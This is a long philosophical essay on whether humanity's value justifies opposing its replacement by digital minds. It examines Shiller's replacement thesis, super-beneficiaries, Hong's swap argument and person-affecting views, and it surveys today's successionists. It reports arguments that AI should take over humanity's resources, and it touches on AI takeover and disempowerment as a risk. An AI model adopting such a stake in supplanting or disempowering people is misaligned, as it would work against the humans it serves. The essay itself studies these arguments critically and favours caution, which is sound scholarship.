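# Can the Value of Present Humanity Justify Opposing Replacement by AI?

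## What human replacement means and what "present humanity" refers to

Human replacement is an outcome in which artificial minds take the place and resources that humans would otherwise have had. People who would welcome this hold some form of successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity or may rightly do so, usually because they think artificial minds could live better lives than people do. Their opponents reply that humans as they now exist are worth keeping, even if something better could replace them.

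The dispute is mostly, though perhaps not entirely, about moral philosophy. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that a large fraction of the people involved in AI development hold or lean heavily towards utilitarianism, whose central goal is the greatest total wellbeing. That is an opponent's estimate, and a utilitarian would have to accept much more before favouring replacement, including that machines can have wellbeing.

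A digital mind, in this debate, is a computer-based system that has welfare or some other property that makes it matter for its own sake. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, but common candidates include pleasure and the satisfaction of desires. A being has moral status if others owe it consideration directly, so that they can wrong it. Mogensen (2023) reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many philosophers take sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) to be both necessary and sufficient for moral status. On that account, a machine that felt nothing would have no moral status, however intelligent it was. Nobody knows whether digital minds will exist, but both sides mostly grant for the sake of argument that they will and that their lives could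 go better than human lives. Without these assumptions there is little to argue about, since hardly anyone who cares about welfare would want to hand the planet to machines that feel nothing.

### The dwindling case

Suppose that digital minds exist and that their lives are much happier and richer than human ones. Over several generations, people lose interest in having children. Nobody pressures them, and anyone who wants a child can have one. The last human beings grow old in comfort, with good medicine and company, some of it artificial. When the last of them dies, the digital minds remain. What, if anything, has the world lost?

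The case stays close to a real proposal in Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, which argues that humanity should make way for artificial creatures once they could turn the same resources into significantly better lives. Shiller has in mind a "gradual petering out", with each generation significantly smaller than the one before it, and he rules out force and suicide. He sees no reason why the last people need feel despair or loneliness, since they would have each other and their artificial progeny.

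Assuming that everyone would choose this removes objections unrelated to the value of humanity, so any objection that remains must be about that value. Such unanimity is doubtful in practice. If even a modest number of people still wanted children, the species would continue, and ending it would require some kind of pressure.

Dwindling is one of four ways replacement might happen. Machines, or people using them, could also kill everyone. Or humans could survive but lose nearly all their say over what happens and nearly all their resources, with land, energy and raw materials going to digital minds. Or people could change gradually, through enhancement or by moving their minds onto computers, until whoever remains bears little resemblance to anyone alive now. These routes can combine. For example, a population that has lost its economic role might then have fewer children. But they call for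 different objections, because an objection to killing doesn't by itself address the other three.

Nearly every moral theory condemns the killing. It takes the lives of people who want to go on living, without their consent, and causes terror and pain. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) sets out four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people who already exist, and involve various psychological traumas. She then argues that a contractualist, who judges conduct by whether one could justify it to each person it affects, can admit only the last two. Either is enough to condemn a massacre. The exceptions are theories that rank outcomes by total welfare and tell people to bring about the best one. On those theories the deaths count heavily against replacement,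 but enough happiness among the successors could still outweigh them.

In the dwindling case, neither of the reasons that Finneron-Burns allows the contractualist applies. Nobody dies early and, if the last generation really is content, nobody suffers a trauma, so a contractualist of her kind seems to have no complaint. This makes dwindling the hard test for anyone who thinks humanity is worth keeping. Killing people is wrong whether or not humanity has any special value, so its wrongness is no evidence that humanity has one.

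Opponents of replacement also can't simply borrow the familiar arguments about why extinction would be a disaster, because many of those arguments assume an empty future with no more joy or discovery. Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The dwindling case involves terminal but not final extinction, and its future is far from empty.

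The two remaining routes are less clear tests. People who lose their resources and power against their will can object that this is unjust, whatever one thinks of humanity's value. If they give those things up willingly, the case begins to look like dwindling. With gradual transformation, it is uncertain whether anyone has been replaced.

### Who could complain?

The dwindling case does not rob future human beings of their lives, because those people never come to exist. Which people come to exist depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, so almost any large choice a society makes will change who is born later. Suppose a society keeps burning fuel for its own economic gain and leaves a hotter, poorer world. The people who live in that world would not have existed if the society had burned less, because different couples would have had children at different times. If their lives are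 still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off than they would have been. Most people think the policy is wrong anyway, but it is hard to explain why. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Dwindling makes the puzzle starker because the missing people never exist if humanity ends. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, note that Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick deny that people can have an interest in being brought into existence, though both think causing extinction would be wrong for other reasons. If humans who never exist miss nothing, the same is true of digital minds, so the successionist cannot say that humanity wrongs digital minds by declining to build them.

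How much weight to put on this depends on one's axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse. Mogensen treats axiology as relevant to what people ought to do but doesn't assume it is the only consideration, so someone can agree that an outcome would be best and still think it wrong to bring it about.

On an impartial view, a given amount of welfare counts equally no matter who has it, even if they do not yet exist. Someone who holds such a view can compare a future full of people with a future full of digital minds and ask which contains the better lives. In the dwindling case, the digital future does by stipulation. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse, or worse in an important respect, only if it is worse for some particular individual. In its strictest form, this view rules out both the successionist's claim that the digital future is better and the claim that the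 end of humanity is worse, because no one is better or worse off.

Neither view by itself gives a reason to keep humanity going in the dwindling case, but the idea of final value may. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it brings about. A cathedral might have final value even if a car park on the same site would please more people. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for ensuring humanity's survival. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, and the other is that sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its final value. If something like the second reason is right, there could be a loss in the dwindling case even though there is no victim.

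### What "humanity" names

Anyone who says that humanity has final value should be able to say what has that value, and "humanity as it now exists" is ambiguous. It can refer to the individuals alive today, or to the species, the chain of generations that includes people not yet conceived. It can also refer to the present human way of life, meaning the languages, families, arts and ambitions that people have now and the values they live by.

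Caring about the people alive today is different from caring about the species, and in practice the two can favor different choices. A person can care deeply about everyone now living and feel no loyalty to the species and its potential descendants. Such a person might want advanced AI sooner, because faster medical progress could save old people who would otherwise die, and might accept some added risk to the species in exchange. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, a later paper on what the word means, gives an example in which the species benefits at the expense of living people. Deep cuts in consumption to avert a climate catastrophe could lengthen humanity's lifespan while lowering the well-being of those who make them. In the dwindling case, the people alive today lose nothing, so an objection to it has to rest on the species or on the way of life.

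Finneron-Burns spends most of her paper arguing against the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings. She tests it against three imagined disasters. In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In "The Stupid Virus", an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, so *Homo sapiens* survives without complex language, art or science. In "Hell on Earth", every human life is wretched because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. She expects most readers to feel that humanity has not survived in these cases, even though the species has. She also takes an example from Frick, in which each human generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that any earlier one existed. Frick judges that much of what people mean by humanity has gone in this case too.

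These cases are persuasive up to a point. They suggest that people mainly value what humans can do and how they live, and that belonging to a biological species is not enough. But someone who fully accepts this view has trouble opposing replacement. If humanity is just a set of capacities, such as reason, culture and flourishing, then digital minds with those capacities would continue humanity. Some philosophers accept this. Finneron-Burns cites Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord, who would extend the word to new kinds of moral agents if humans ever gave rise to them. Someone who uses "humanity" as Bostrom or Ord does can campaign against human extinction and still find nothing to oppose in the dwindling case.

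Finneron-Burns resists that result. Her own definition requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity ends if machines take over, even machines that can do everything humans can. She adds that, on her account, intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. The definition fits her cases well, but it doesn't show that the end of humanity, so defined, would be bad. A successionist can agree that humanity ends in the dwindling case and still ask what is so bad about that. She acknowledges that anyone who insists on human bodies must explain why they matter. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may matter to human beings that humans are the ones doing the things machines could also do, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos.

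Mogensen thinks the right meaning of "human" depends on why one cares about survival. Someone who wants to conserve an existing thing of value will count future beings as human if they resemble present people in mind and body, but will exclude radically alien descendants. Someone who cares about the quality of the values that steer the future will not mind how alien the descendants are, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". He also points out that the choice of meaning matters less in the near term. If extinction happened in the next few decades, the end of the species would very probably coincide with the end of humanity on any more concrete reading. The readings diverge over centuries, or sooner if AI speeds up the changes.

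Everyone alive today will die, which further complicates the idea of keeping what now exists. We can keep a great monument by leaving it alone and making repairs. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest instead. Keeping a forest doesn't require planting more forests, but it does require new trees to replace those that fall. So a person who wants to keep humanity must want some new human beings to exist, and should be able to say at least roughly how many.

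### The preservation premise

The preservation premise is the claim that human beings as they now exist have a value that gives reason to keep them, even if something better could replace them. A defender can hold it while conceding that digital minds surpass humans in every comparison of welfare and talent. As just described, "as they now exist" can refer to the species or to its way of life, and a defender's answer in some cases will depend on which they mean. The Stupid Virus destroys the way of life but spares the species, whereas Dwindling ends the species, though some of the way of life might go on among digital minds who still play the music and argue about the books.

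The premise is that there is a reason to oppose replacement, which is a much weaker claim than an absolute ban. A promise to meet a friend gives someone a reason to go, and an emergency on the road can outweigh that reason without showing that the promise didn't matter. An absolute ban would apply even if the alternative to replacement were Hell on Earth with no prospect of relief, and it is hard to see what value in humanity would justify that. Finneron-Burns wants humanity preserved but is unsure whether its value could outweigh great suffering among its members.

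Treating the premise as a reason to continue the human line also avoids the ugly implication that anyone may compel the contented last generation to have children. Shiller, who argues for replacement, similarly calls it the good and decent thing for the species to do but declines to call it obligatory. He allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have human children anyway.

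It remains open how strong the reason is, and a weak one would change very little. Shiller is willing to suppose that a species has value in itself, but replies that valuing a species need not mean preserving it whatever the sacrifice. He thinks it would be enough to keep a token number of people in small communities and give the vast majority of resources to artificial creatures. A defender of present humanity who wants more than that has to show that the reason is strong enough to justify leaving land, energy and materials with human beings when digital minds would, by hypothesis, live better on them.

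## The impartial case for letting AI replace humans

Shiller's argument for giving land, energy and materials to digital minds rests on two assumptions about technology and a moral principle that closely resembles something most people already believe about climate change.

### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that are like natural ones in every morally important way. Such minds could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He defends this assumption only briefly, in a footnote, where he argues that engineers are copying the main functions of neurons with growing success. If interactions between neurons control what people do, then artificial neurons arranged in the right way should produce the same behaviour. He grants that whether such a creature would feel anything is debatable, but he thinks it would be hard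 to deny that it would.

Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out the traits that make human lives go badly. Humans evolved through selection for survival, which promoted their well-being only so far as it helped them survive. So they age and fall ill, want things they can't have, give in to temptations and treat each other cruelly. He sees no reason why an intelligent being must have these faults. This is a large assumption, because designers would have to build a mind and also control its character.

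The moral part starts from what Shiller calls the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. People should not improve their own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if their choice also changes who will belong to those generations. A society violates this principle if it burns fuel for its own gain and leaves behind a hotter, poorer world. Shiller then proposes a counterpart, the Future Beneficence Principle. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice, again even if this changes who exists.

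Many people would accept the ban on harm but resist the duty to benefit. Shiller argues that the non-identity problem makes the two hard to separate. Since the people who burned the fuel have not made anyone in the hotter world worse off, the ban can only forbid choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. A society that passes up a much better future also makes that choice.

Shiller considers two other ways of telling the principles apart. The first is that burning fuel produces a bad future, while declining to help merely allows a mediocre one, but he finds the distinction between doing and allowing suspect. The second is that harm pushes the future below the course it was already on. He replies that when the future depends so heavily on what people now choose, it is unclear what that could mean. Besides, nearly every large policy does some good and some harm in the distant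 future, so if only the harms counted, people could hardly justify any policy.

Someone could still resist by holding that burning the fuel is wrong because it leaves future people below a decent standard of life, whether or not a better future was available. This explanation can handle policies with mixed effects, because it counts lifting people up to the standard as a benefit. But it doesn't require a society whose descendants will live decently to exchange them for descendants who would live superbly. Shiller deliberately gives no account of why people have obligations to the future, so he hasn't excluded this one. However, it implies that a society may choose a merely decent future over a wonderful one to save itself a trivial expense, which many people will find hard to accept.

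Shiller moves from beneficence to artificial minds by borrowing from the ethics of reproduction. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that prospective parents who can select among possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller applies this principle to a choice between human and artificial offspring, and thinks it doesn't matter that the artificial ones would be made of silicon. He thinks the reason to choose the offspring with better lives is stronger here than in Savulescu's case, because the gain would recur in every later generation.

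Resources are finite, so those that support humans can't go to creatures who could live better on them. He derives the Artificial Replacement Thesis from this, which holds that once people can design such creatures, they should bring about human extinction and devote humanity's resources to them. He says in a footnote that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that people should also end all animal life on Earth because wild animals suffer so much.

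Shiller's thesis excludes force and suicide and leaves people free to have human children. These limits fit his starting principle, which calls only for comparatively small sacrifices. They also make his thesis milder than one that ranks outcomes only by total welfare, which would count the present generation's losses along with everything else but set no separate limit on them.

Improving humans would be an alternative to replacing them, but Shiller argues that it is probably easier to build a good mind from scratch than to repair one that nobody designed for repair. He adds that even if medicine perfected everyone, humans would still need food and space that could support more artificial lives. If struggle and imperfection add depth to a life, he argues, designers could include as much of them as is good for a creature, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had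 the ideal amount.

Shiller invites sceptics to read the argument as a reductio and reject one of its assumptions, and he sees three natural ways to do so. First, they can deny that artificial minds are possible, or that anyone could ever know they exist. Shiller finds the doubt about knowledge very reasonable but precarious to rely on, because a better understanding of minds could remove it. Second, they can hold that human value is not easy to replace, though Shiller says he can't see what the irreplaceable thing would be. Artificial minds lack naturalness by definition, but he thinks it ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. Third, they can hold that people owe very little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents. Anyone who accepts the preservation premise disagrees with Shiller on the second point.

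### Super-beneficiaries

Shiller says little about how much better artificial lives might be. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) try to fill this gap with the idea of a super-beneficiary, a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. The idea goes back to the "utility monster" that Robert Nozick proposed in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much from whatever others give up that maximising total welfare would mean sacrificing everyone to it. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a single life millions of times better than the best human one, but it is easy to imagine millions of good lives, which digital minds might supply.

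Digital minds could multiply very quickly because software is easy to copy. Growth that would take humans centuries might take them a fraction of one lifetime. They could also need fewer resources, since they need no housing or transport and do not fall ill. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one person needs for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 times as much life for the same energy. They also think it likely that, given enough hardware, digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human minds, so one calendar year might hold thousands of years of experience.

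If welfare is pleasure, designers could give AIs more of it by leaving out the boredom and tolerance that dull human pleasures. More speculatively, they could build minds capable of greater pleasures than a human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think that human pleasure is limited. An animal in a fire can lose every future chance of reproducing within moments, while no single meal or mating gains it anything comparable. Selection would therefore have favoured pains that are more intense than any pleasure. A designer could make the best pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

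If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a designer could create minds with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would refuse to count a desire that pointless. But a digital mind could also want love, knowledge and achievement, and get them with few resources in a virtual world. Building minds with superhumanly strong desires is more problematic, because the standard mathematics of preference compares an agent's desires only with each other and provides no common scale for comparing desires between minds.

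Some philosophers think welfare includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and moral virtue, regardless of how anyone feels about them. Digital minds could surpass humans in these too, for instance by keeping up more and deeper friendships over much longer lives. Shulman and Bostrom last consider the size of a mind. The most welfare for a given quantity of resources might come from huge numbers of tiny minds or from a few enormous ones. It would be a strange coincidence if the best size were that of a human brain.

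Shulman and Bostrom call the case fairly robust because only one of these nine possibilities needs to be achievable for super-beneficiaries to exist. They seem right that designers could eventually create such minds, provided digital minds can have welfare at all. The case that designers will create them is much weaker, since companies that build digital minds may have little interest in making them happy.

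Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, whose moral status is higher than a human's, so that their interests would count for more than equal human interests. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel explores how a being with far greater capacities for pleasure or reason might come to have such a status. The impartial case works even if digital minds have only the same moral status as humans, as long as they gain more from the same resources.

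Once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that people should transfer all their resources to them and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful for something. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this, but they argue that non-utilitarians who believe in equal treatment and reproductive freedom face a version of the problem too. If a state pays everyone an equal basic income, including digital minds that are free to reproduce, each payment shrinks as the minds multiply, until it can still run a computer program but can no longer feed a person.

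Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything for themselves, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The compromise depends heavily on that wealth, because 0.01 per cent of today's economy would support fewer than a million people at the present average standard of living. The arrangement would also have to last, and they acknowledge that the greater challenge is to stop one side from trampling the other later.

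### Beneficent Replacement

The compromise is a hedge for people who are unsure which moral view is right or who want to avoid a conflict, but it does not show that the mixed world is better. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, argues that most theories of value rank complete replacement highest. He wants to resist this result even under assumptions that make it harder to resist. He assumes that only welfare has value, that people ought to do whatever has the best consequences, and that digital minds certainly have welfare.

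Suppose that the resources needed for one happy human could instead support 10 digital minds, each with 100 times as much welfare. According to Hong's principle of Beneficent Replacement, replacing one happy human in any population with 10 such minds makes the population better. In a world of 100 happy humans, the first replacement leaves 99 humans and 10 digital minds, and the hundredth leaves 1,000 digital minds and no humans. If every replacement is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, then the world without humans is the best in the series. Someone could reach this conclusion by judging only the individual replacements, without judging human extinction directly.

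Suppose a happy human has a welfare of 1. Each swap then takes away 1 and adds 1,000, so total welfare rises from 100 to 100,000. Average welfare rises from 1 to about 10 after the first swap and reaches 100 after the last. Many theorists must therefore approve of the swaps, including those who rank outcomes by total welfare and those who rank them by average welfare.

Prioritarians, who give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, look like more promising allies for humanity. They typically apply a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root, to each individual's welfare and then add up the results:

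*overall good = √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ*

Here each *w* is the welfare of one individual. A human still contributes 1, and a digital mind with welfare of 100 contributes only 10. But 10 digital minds replace each human, so each swap subtracts 1 and adds 100. Even a prioritarian who gives no value to welfare above the human maximum has to accept the swap, since each of the 10 digital minds counts for at least as much as the human they replace. Giving priority to the badly off matters when deciding who should receive a benefit, but a swap leaves no badly off human to prioritize.

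Critical-level utilitarians hold that a life makes the world better if its welfare is above some threshold, *c*, and worse if it is below. Replacing one human life at welfare 1 with ten AI lives at welfare 100 therefore changes the value of the world by 10(100 − *c*) − (1 − *c*), or 999 − 9*c*, which is a gain whenever the threshold is below 111. A threshold above 111 would block the swap, but as Hong remarks, this does not help a defender of humanity. Every happy human life would then make the world worse by more than 110, so a theorist who adopts such a threshold should want humanity to die out even if nothing replaces it.

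Hong's argument would also hold with far smaller figures. If a single digital mind with a slightly better life could take each human's place, people who rank worlds by total welfare, average welfare, the square-root formula or a critical level would still favour every swap. So it does little good to object that real digital minds would not be a thousand times more efficient than people, since any reliable advantage is enough.

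Hong finds that, among existing views that rank outcomes only by welfare, only strict person-affecting views can reject the swaps. He proposes a new theory that gives weight to the welfare of groups. He allows that people may also have other kinds of reasons to reject the swaps, because they value something besides welfare or think it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome.

### Who favours replacement today

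Successionism also has supporters outside philosophy. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about building a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel attended and describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. One researcher from a major AI company told her it would be all right if no humans survived, because the human spirit would live on in AI systems, which learned from human writing.

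Samuel considers the view highly influential. David A. Price, in a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls it a niche position with influential believers. Both could be right, but neither gives much idea of how many people hold the view. Attendance at Faggella's symposium is poor evidence of agreement, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went there to argue that AI should remain a tool. A critic writing in *Why I am not a successionist* believes that a large fraction of people working on AI safety would accept replacement by a good enough AI, but this is only an impression.

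Several views are easy to confuse with successionism. Samuel also met transhumanists, who want to transform humanity with technology but keep some version of it going. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could fade away as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or merge with machines. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he saw merging as the best chance of survival. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions. Humans could go on living and having children under that arrangement, but they would lose much of their say over important decisions.

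Successionists also give different reasons, and only some of them concern welfare. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asks whether people should hand the flame on if AI could carry it further and experience bliss that humans can't imagine, which is close to Shiller's argument. The Martin Rees episode of Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". On a welfare view, whether AIs are conscious matters, but consciousness isn't a sufficient reason to step aside, because a conscious mind can be miserable.

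Other successionists appeal to intelligence or to the direction of cosmic history. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, and Vox quotes him describing it as faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thought that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win. But winning a competition only shows that a mind is good at competing. The universe could also become more intelligent without anyone in it feeling anything, and an impartial welfare theorist would have no reason to welcome that.

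The economist Robin Hanson makes a more careful evolutionary case in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a descendant is a later thing that shares an earlier thing's tendencies because the earlier thing caused it to, and DNA is only one way this happens. Human culture also evolves, and advanced AI systems inherit much of it, so Hanson counts them as literally humanity's descendants. He adds that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

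Hanson may well be right about the word "descendants", but by his definition a computer virus that can alter its own copies has descendants too. He thinks some descendants deserve more indulgence than others, and his criteria include how much they inherit and how widely they are likely to spread, but not whether their lives are good for them. The tendency to indulge descendants is also only a fact about how evolved creatures behave, and it leaves open whether people should act on it here. Someone moved by the welfare argument can't count Hanson's or Verdon's reasoning as further support for it, because a successor that feels nothing could satisfy both.

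### Reasons for caution that do not favour humans

People who want to slow AI down often argue that the future could contain so many good lives that even slightly reducing the risk of losing it justifies a delay. Advanced AI might kill or disempower humanity, so they think it is worth taking extra time to make it safe. A successionist can object that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid strike, which could leave a dead planet, than to an AI takeover, which could leave a civilisation with an enormous number of digital minds. If those minds would have lives as good as human lives, anyone who still calls the takeover a loss of nearly all future value must be favouring the human species.

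The objection is a fair criticism of people who say they count all welfare equally but have never asked what the AI civilisation would be like. But an impartial person still has reason to worry about replacement, because the digital minds might have no welfare, or terrible lives, or they might fill the world with things that benefit nobody.

Of these possibilities, the absence of welfare may trouble a strict total utilitarian less than one would expect. In Hong's example, each swap exchanges 1 unit of welfare for 1,000. Someone who maximises expected total welfare, and whose only worry is that digital minds feel nothing, should accept the swap if the chance that they have the welfare Hong supposes is even slightly above one in a thousand. Most people would recoil from staking humanity on those odds, but doubt about machine consciousness is not enough to explain why.

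The prospect of bad lives changes the calculation much more. Minds that can feel more pleasure than any human might also be able to feel more pain, and Shulman and Bostrom say that any reasonable compromise must guard against the efficient production of misery. They describe how competition could push workers' wages down to the cost of running them if people can copy them at will. Owners could also keep deleting older minds to make room for more productive ones, so that enormous numbers of minds die young. If the possible misery is as great as the possible bliss, replacing humans is worthwhile only if a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, and nobody can now say with any confidence that it is.

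The worry that AI would devote the future to worthless ends is more complicated. The standard example is an AI that covers the planet with paperclips. If the AI were conscious and took satisfaction in making them, a utilitarian would have to count that satisfaction, just as they count a person's pleasure in owning an expensive watch. Humans don't run the world to maximise welfare either. They spend most of what they have on themselves and their families, and they cause a great deal of animal suffering. But an impartial person should worry that an AI with no interest in anyone's welfare might do most of its work with machinery that feels nothing, or might not care if its workers suffered.

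The successionist can reply that an AI civilisation might be worse than a human one, but it might also be far better. If nobody knows which, we should suspend judgment, and treating human survival as the safe default assumes a preference for humans without defending it.

The reply has some force. Uncertainty about AI is not evidence that its future would be worse, and people who assume the worst about digital minds should explain why. But people know from their own experience that human lives contain welfare, and they have no comparable knowledge about any machine. More importantly, suspending judgment about which future is better does not make the two choices equally sensible, because humanity can wait and still step aside later, but it cannot reverse its own replacement. If the successors turned out to feel nothing, no human would be left to discover it, and the successors might not want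 to bring humans back.

Even by the successionist's own reasoning, waiting would lose little value. Suppose civilisation could last another million years, each equally valuable. Delaying replacement by a century would lose at most a hundredth of one per cent of that value. If a century of research into consciousness and the design of minds raised the expected value of the eventual decision by more than that, an impartial person should wait. The argument about asteroids therefore applies here after all, because a planet of unfeeling machines would destroy the future's value as completely as an impact would.

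Delay has drawbacks that this sum leaves out. People alive now might die without medicines that advanced AI would have discovered, although a ban on replacing humanity need not be a ban on medical AI. Humanity might also destroy itself in the meantime and leave no successor. And from an impartial view, waiting gains nothing unless people use the time to learn more about digital minds. These drawbacks affect how long to wait and what to do meanwhile, but they seem unlikely to favour replacement while so little is known.

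None of these reasons for caution depends on the preservation premise, so someone who gives the human species no special weight can accept them all. Shiller could accept them too, since his thesis applies only once people can build creatures with significantly better lives. But because the reasons don't depend on that premise, they no longer apply once the doubts behind them are resolved. In the dwindling case, the digital minds are happy by stipulation, so an impartial thinker has no reason to wait.

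## Views that count only effects on particular people

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that making people happy is morally good, but creating happy people is morally neutral. On this view, a doctor who relieves a patient's pain benefits someone, while a couple who decide against a fourth child deprive nobody, however happy the child would have been. Anyone who accepts this will think the impartial case for replacement rests on a mistake, because it treats the happiness digital minds would have as a reason to create them.

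A strict version of Narveson's slogan can reject Beneficent Replacement, Hong's principle that a population improves when ten far happier digital minds replace one happy human. The slogan therefore looks like a promising start for a defence of humanity. But the strict version has problems, and it protects humanity less than one might expect.

### Why only the strong version blocks the swaps

Hong divides person-affecting views into strong and weak ones. On a strong view, one world is better than another only if it is better for someone, and worse only if it is worse for someone. On a weak view, this test applies to only one important dimension of value. A world that is better for nobody can't be better in that dimension, but it may still be better overall, perhaps because it contains more total welfare.

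Hong's first swap replaces a world of 100 happy humans with one of 99 humans and 10 digital minds. The 99 are equally well off in both worlds, the hundredth human exists only in the first, and the digital minds exist only in the second. Hong assumes that existing with a good life is neither better nor worse for someone than never existing, and not equally good either. The second world is then better for nobody, so a strong theorist can deny that the swap is an improvement. Without this assumption the defence fails, because the ten digital minds would gain enormously by coming into existence.

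The same assumption means that the swap is not worse for the missing human if that human never exists. Killing someone to make room is different because the victim exists in both worlds and loses the rest of a happy life in one of them, which a strong theorist can count as a loss.

A weak theorist agrees that the swap makes nobody better off, but can still hold that it is justified because it raises total welfare from 100 to 1,099. Weak views are therefore compatible with Beneficent Replacement, even if replacement continues until no humans are left.

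Hong uses an example from Derek Parfit to explain why people adopt weak views anyway. A society must decide whether to conserve its environment or exploit it. The numbers below are levels of welfare, and a dash means the group never exists.

| | Present population | Future population A | Future population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 100 | – | 100 |
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | – |

Exploiting gives the present population an extra 10, but it also means that the future population will be A, with mediocre lives at 50, instead of B, with lives at 100. If all the groups are the same size, average welfare across the two generations falls from 100 to 80. Most people think the society should conserve, but this is the non-identity problem again. Exploiting is worse for nobody, so a strong theorist can't say that it is worse.

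A weak theorist can say that conserving is better overall because it produces more welfare in total and on average. But someone who thinks population B's better lives outweigh a small loss to the present generation will struggle to explain why the better lives of digital minds can't do the same. Shiller argues for replacement this way, moving from a ban on exploiting the future to a duty to make way for happier successors. A strong theorist avoids the duty by rejecting the ban. An opponent of replacement who does this can still object to climate damage on behalf of children already alive, but not on behalf of anyone whose existence depends on the decision.

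Some philosophers accept the unwelcome implication that one may create a person with a barely good life when one could have created a different person with a wonderful one. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, by Elliott Thornley, lists eight who have defended it. Others have developed "wide" person-affecting views to avoid it. Thornley presents both groups with a further dilemma based on the non-identity problem.

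Even if a wide view succeeds on its own terms, it is an awkward basis for defending humanity. Suppose that people need not create anyone, but that if they do, it is worse to choose the person with the barely good life. Then the last humans are permitted to leave no successors. But if they want successors and must choose between human children with good lives and digital ones with wonderful lives, whatever made it wrong to choose population A would seem to make it wrong to choose the human children.

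### Incomparable worlds

Hong shows that a strong theorist can't say the world with ten digital minds is exactly as good as the all-human world. Suppose one of the ten is called Super Siri, and imagine a third world that differs from the second only in that Siri has a hundred times as much welfare. This third world must be better than the second, since it is better for Siri and worse for nobody. If the second were exactly as good as the all-human world, the third would have to be better than the all-human world too. But on a strong view it can't be, because nobody is better off in it than in the all-human world, where Siri doesn't exist.

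The world after the swap is therefore incomparable with the original: it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Similarly, someone choosing between becoming a violinist and becoming a doctor may think neither career is better, and may still think so after a small rise in doctors' pay. If the two careers had been exactly equally good, the raise would have made becoming a doctor the better choice.

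Hong argues that a strong person-affecting view must treat any two worlds with different populations as incomparable. If a society's choice affected who is born, the society could then never say that one resulting future is better than another, even if one contained superb lives and the other contained lives barely worth living.

The philosopher Ralf Bader defends a related view that allows comparisons between populations of the same size. He can still refuse to compare the worlds in Hong's example, because each swap replaces one mind with ten. But a successionist could instead propose replacing each human with a single digital mind that has a slightly better life. The population would then stay the same size, and Bader's view would apparently let the successionist compare the two worlds and prefer the digital one. A defender of humanity needs to rule out that comparison too.

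Hong doesn't treat these objections as a refutation, because Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several plausible principles about populations can't all be true, so every theory in the field has some implausible consequence. Hong is also dissatisfied with a strong person-affecting view because it implies only that a world of digital minds alone is not better than a world that includes humans. He wants a theory on which it is worse.

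### What follows for each route to replacement

A person-affecting theorist can condemn killing everyone because it would make every living person worse off, at least if they had good lives ahead of them. The theorist can also condemn taking land, energy and income from living people and leaving them poor. On this view, the extra welfare that digital minds might get from those resources doesn't compensate for these losses if the minds don't yet exist.

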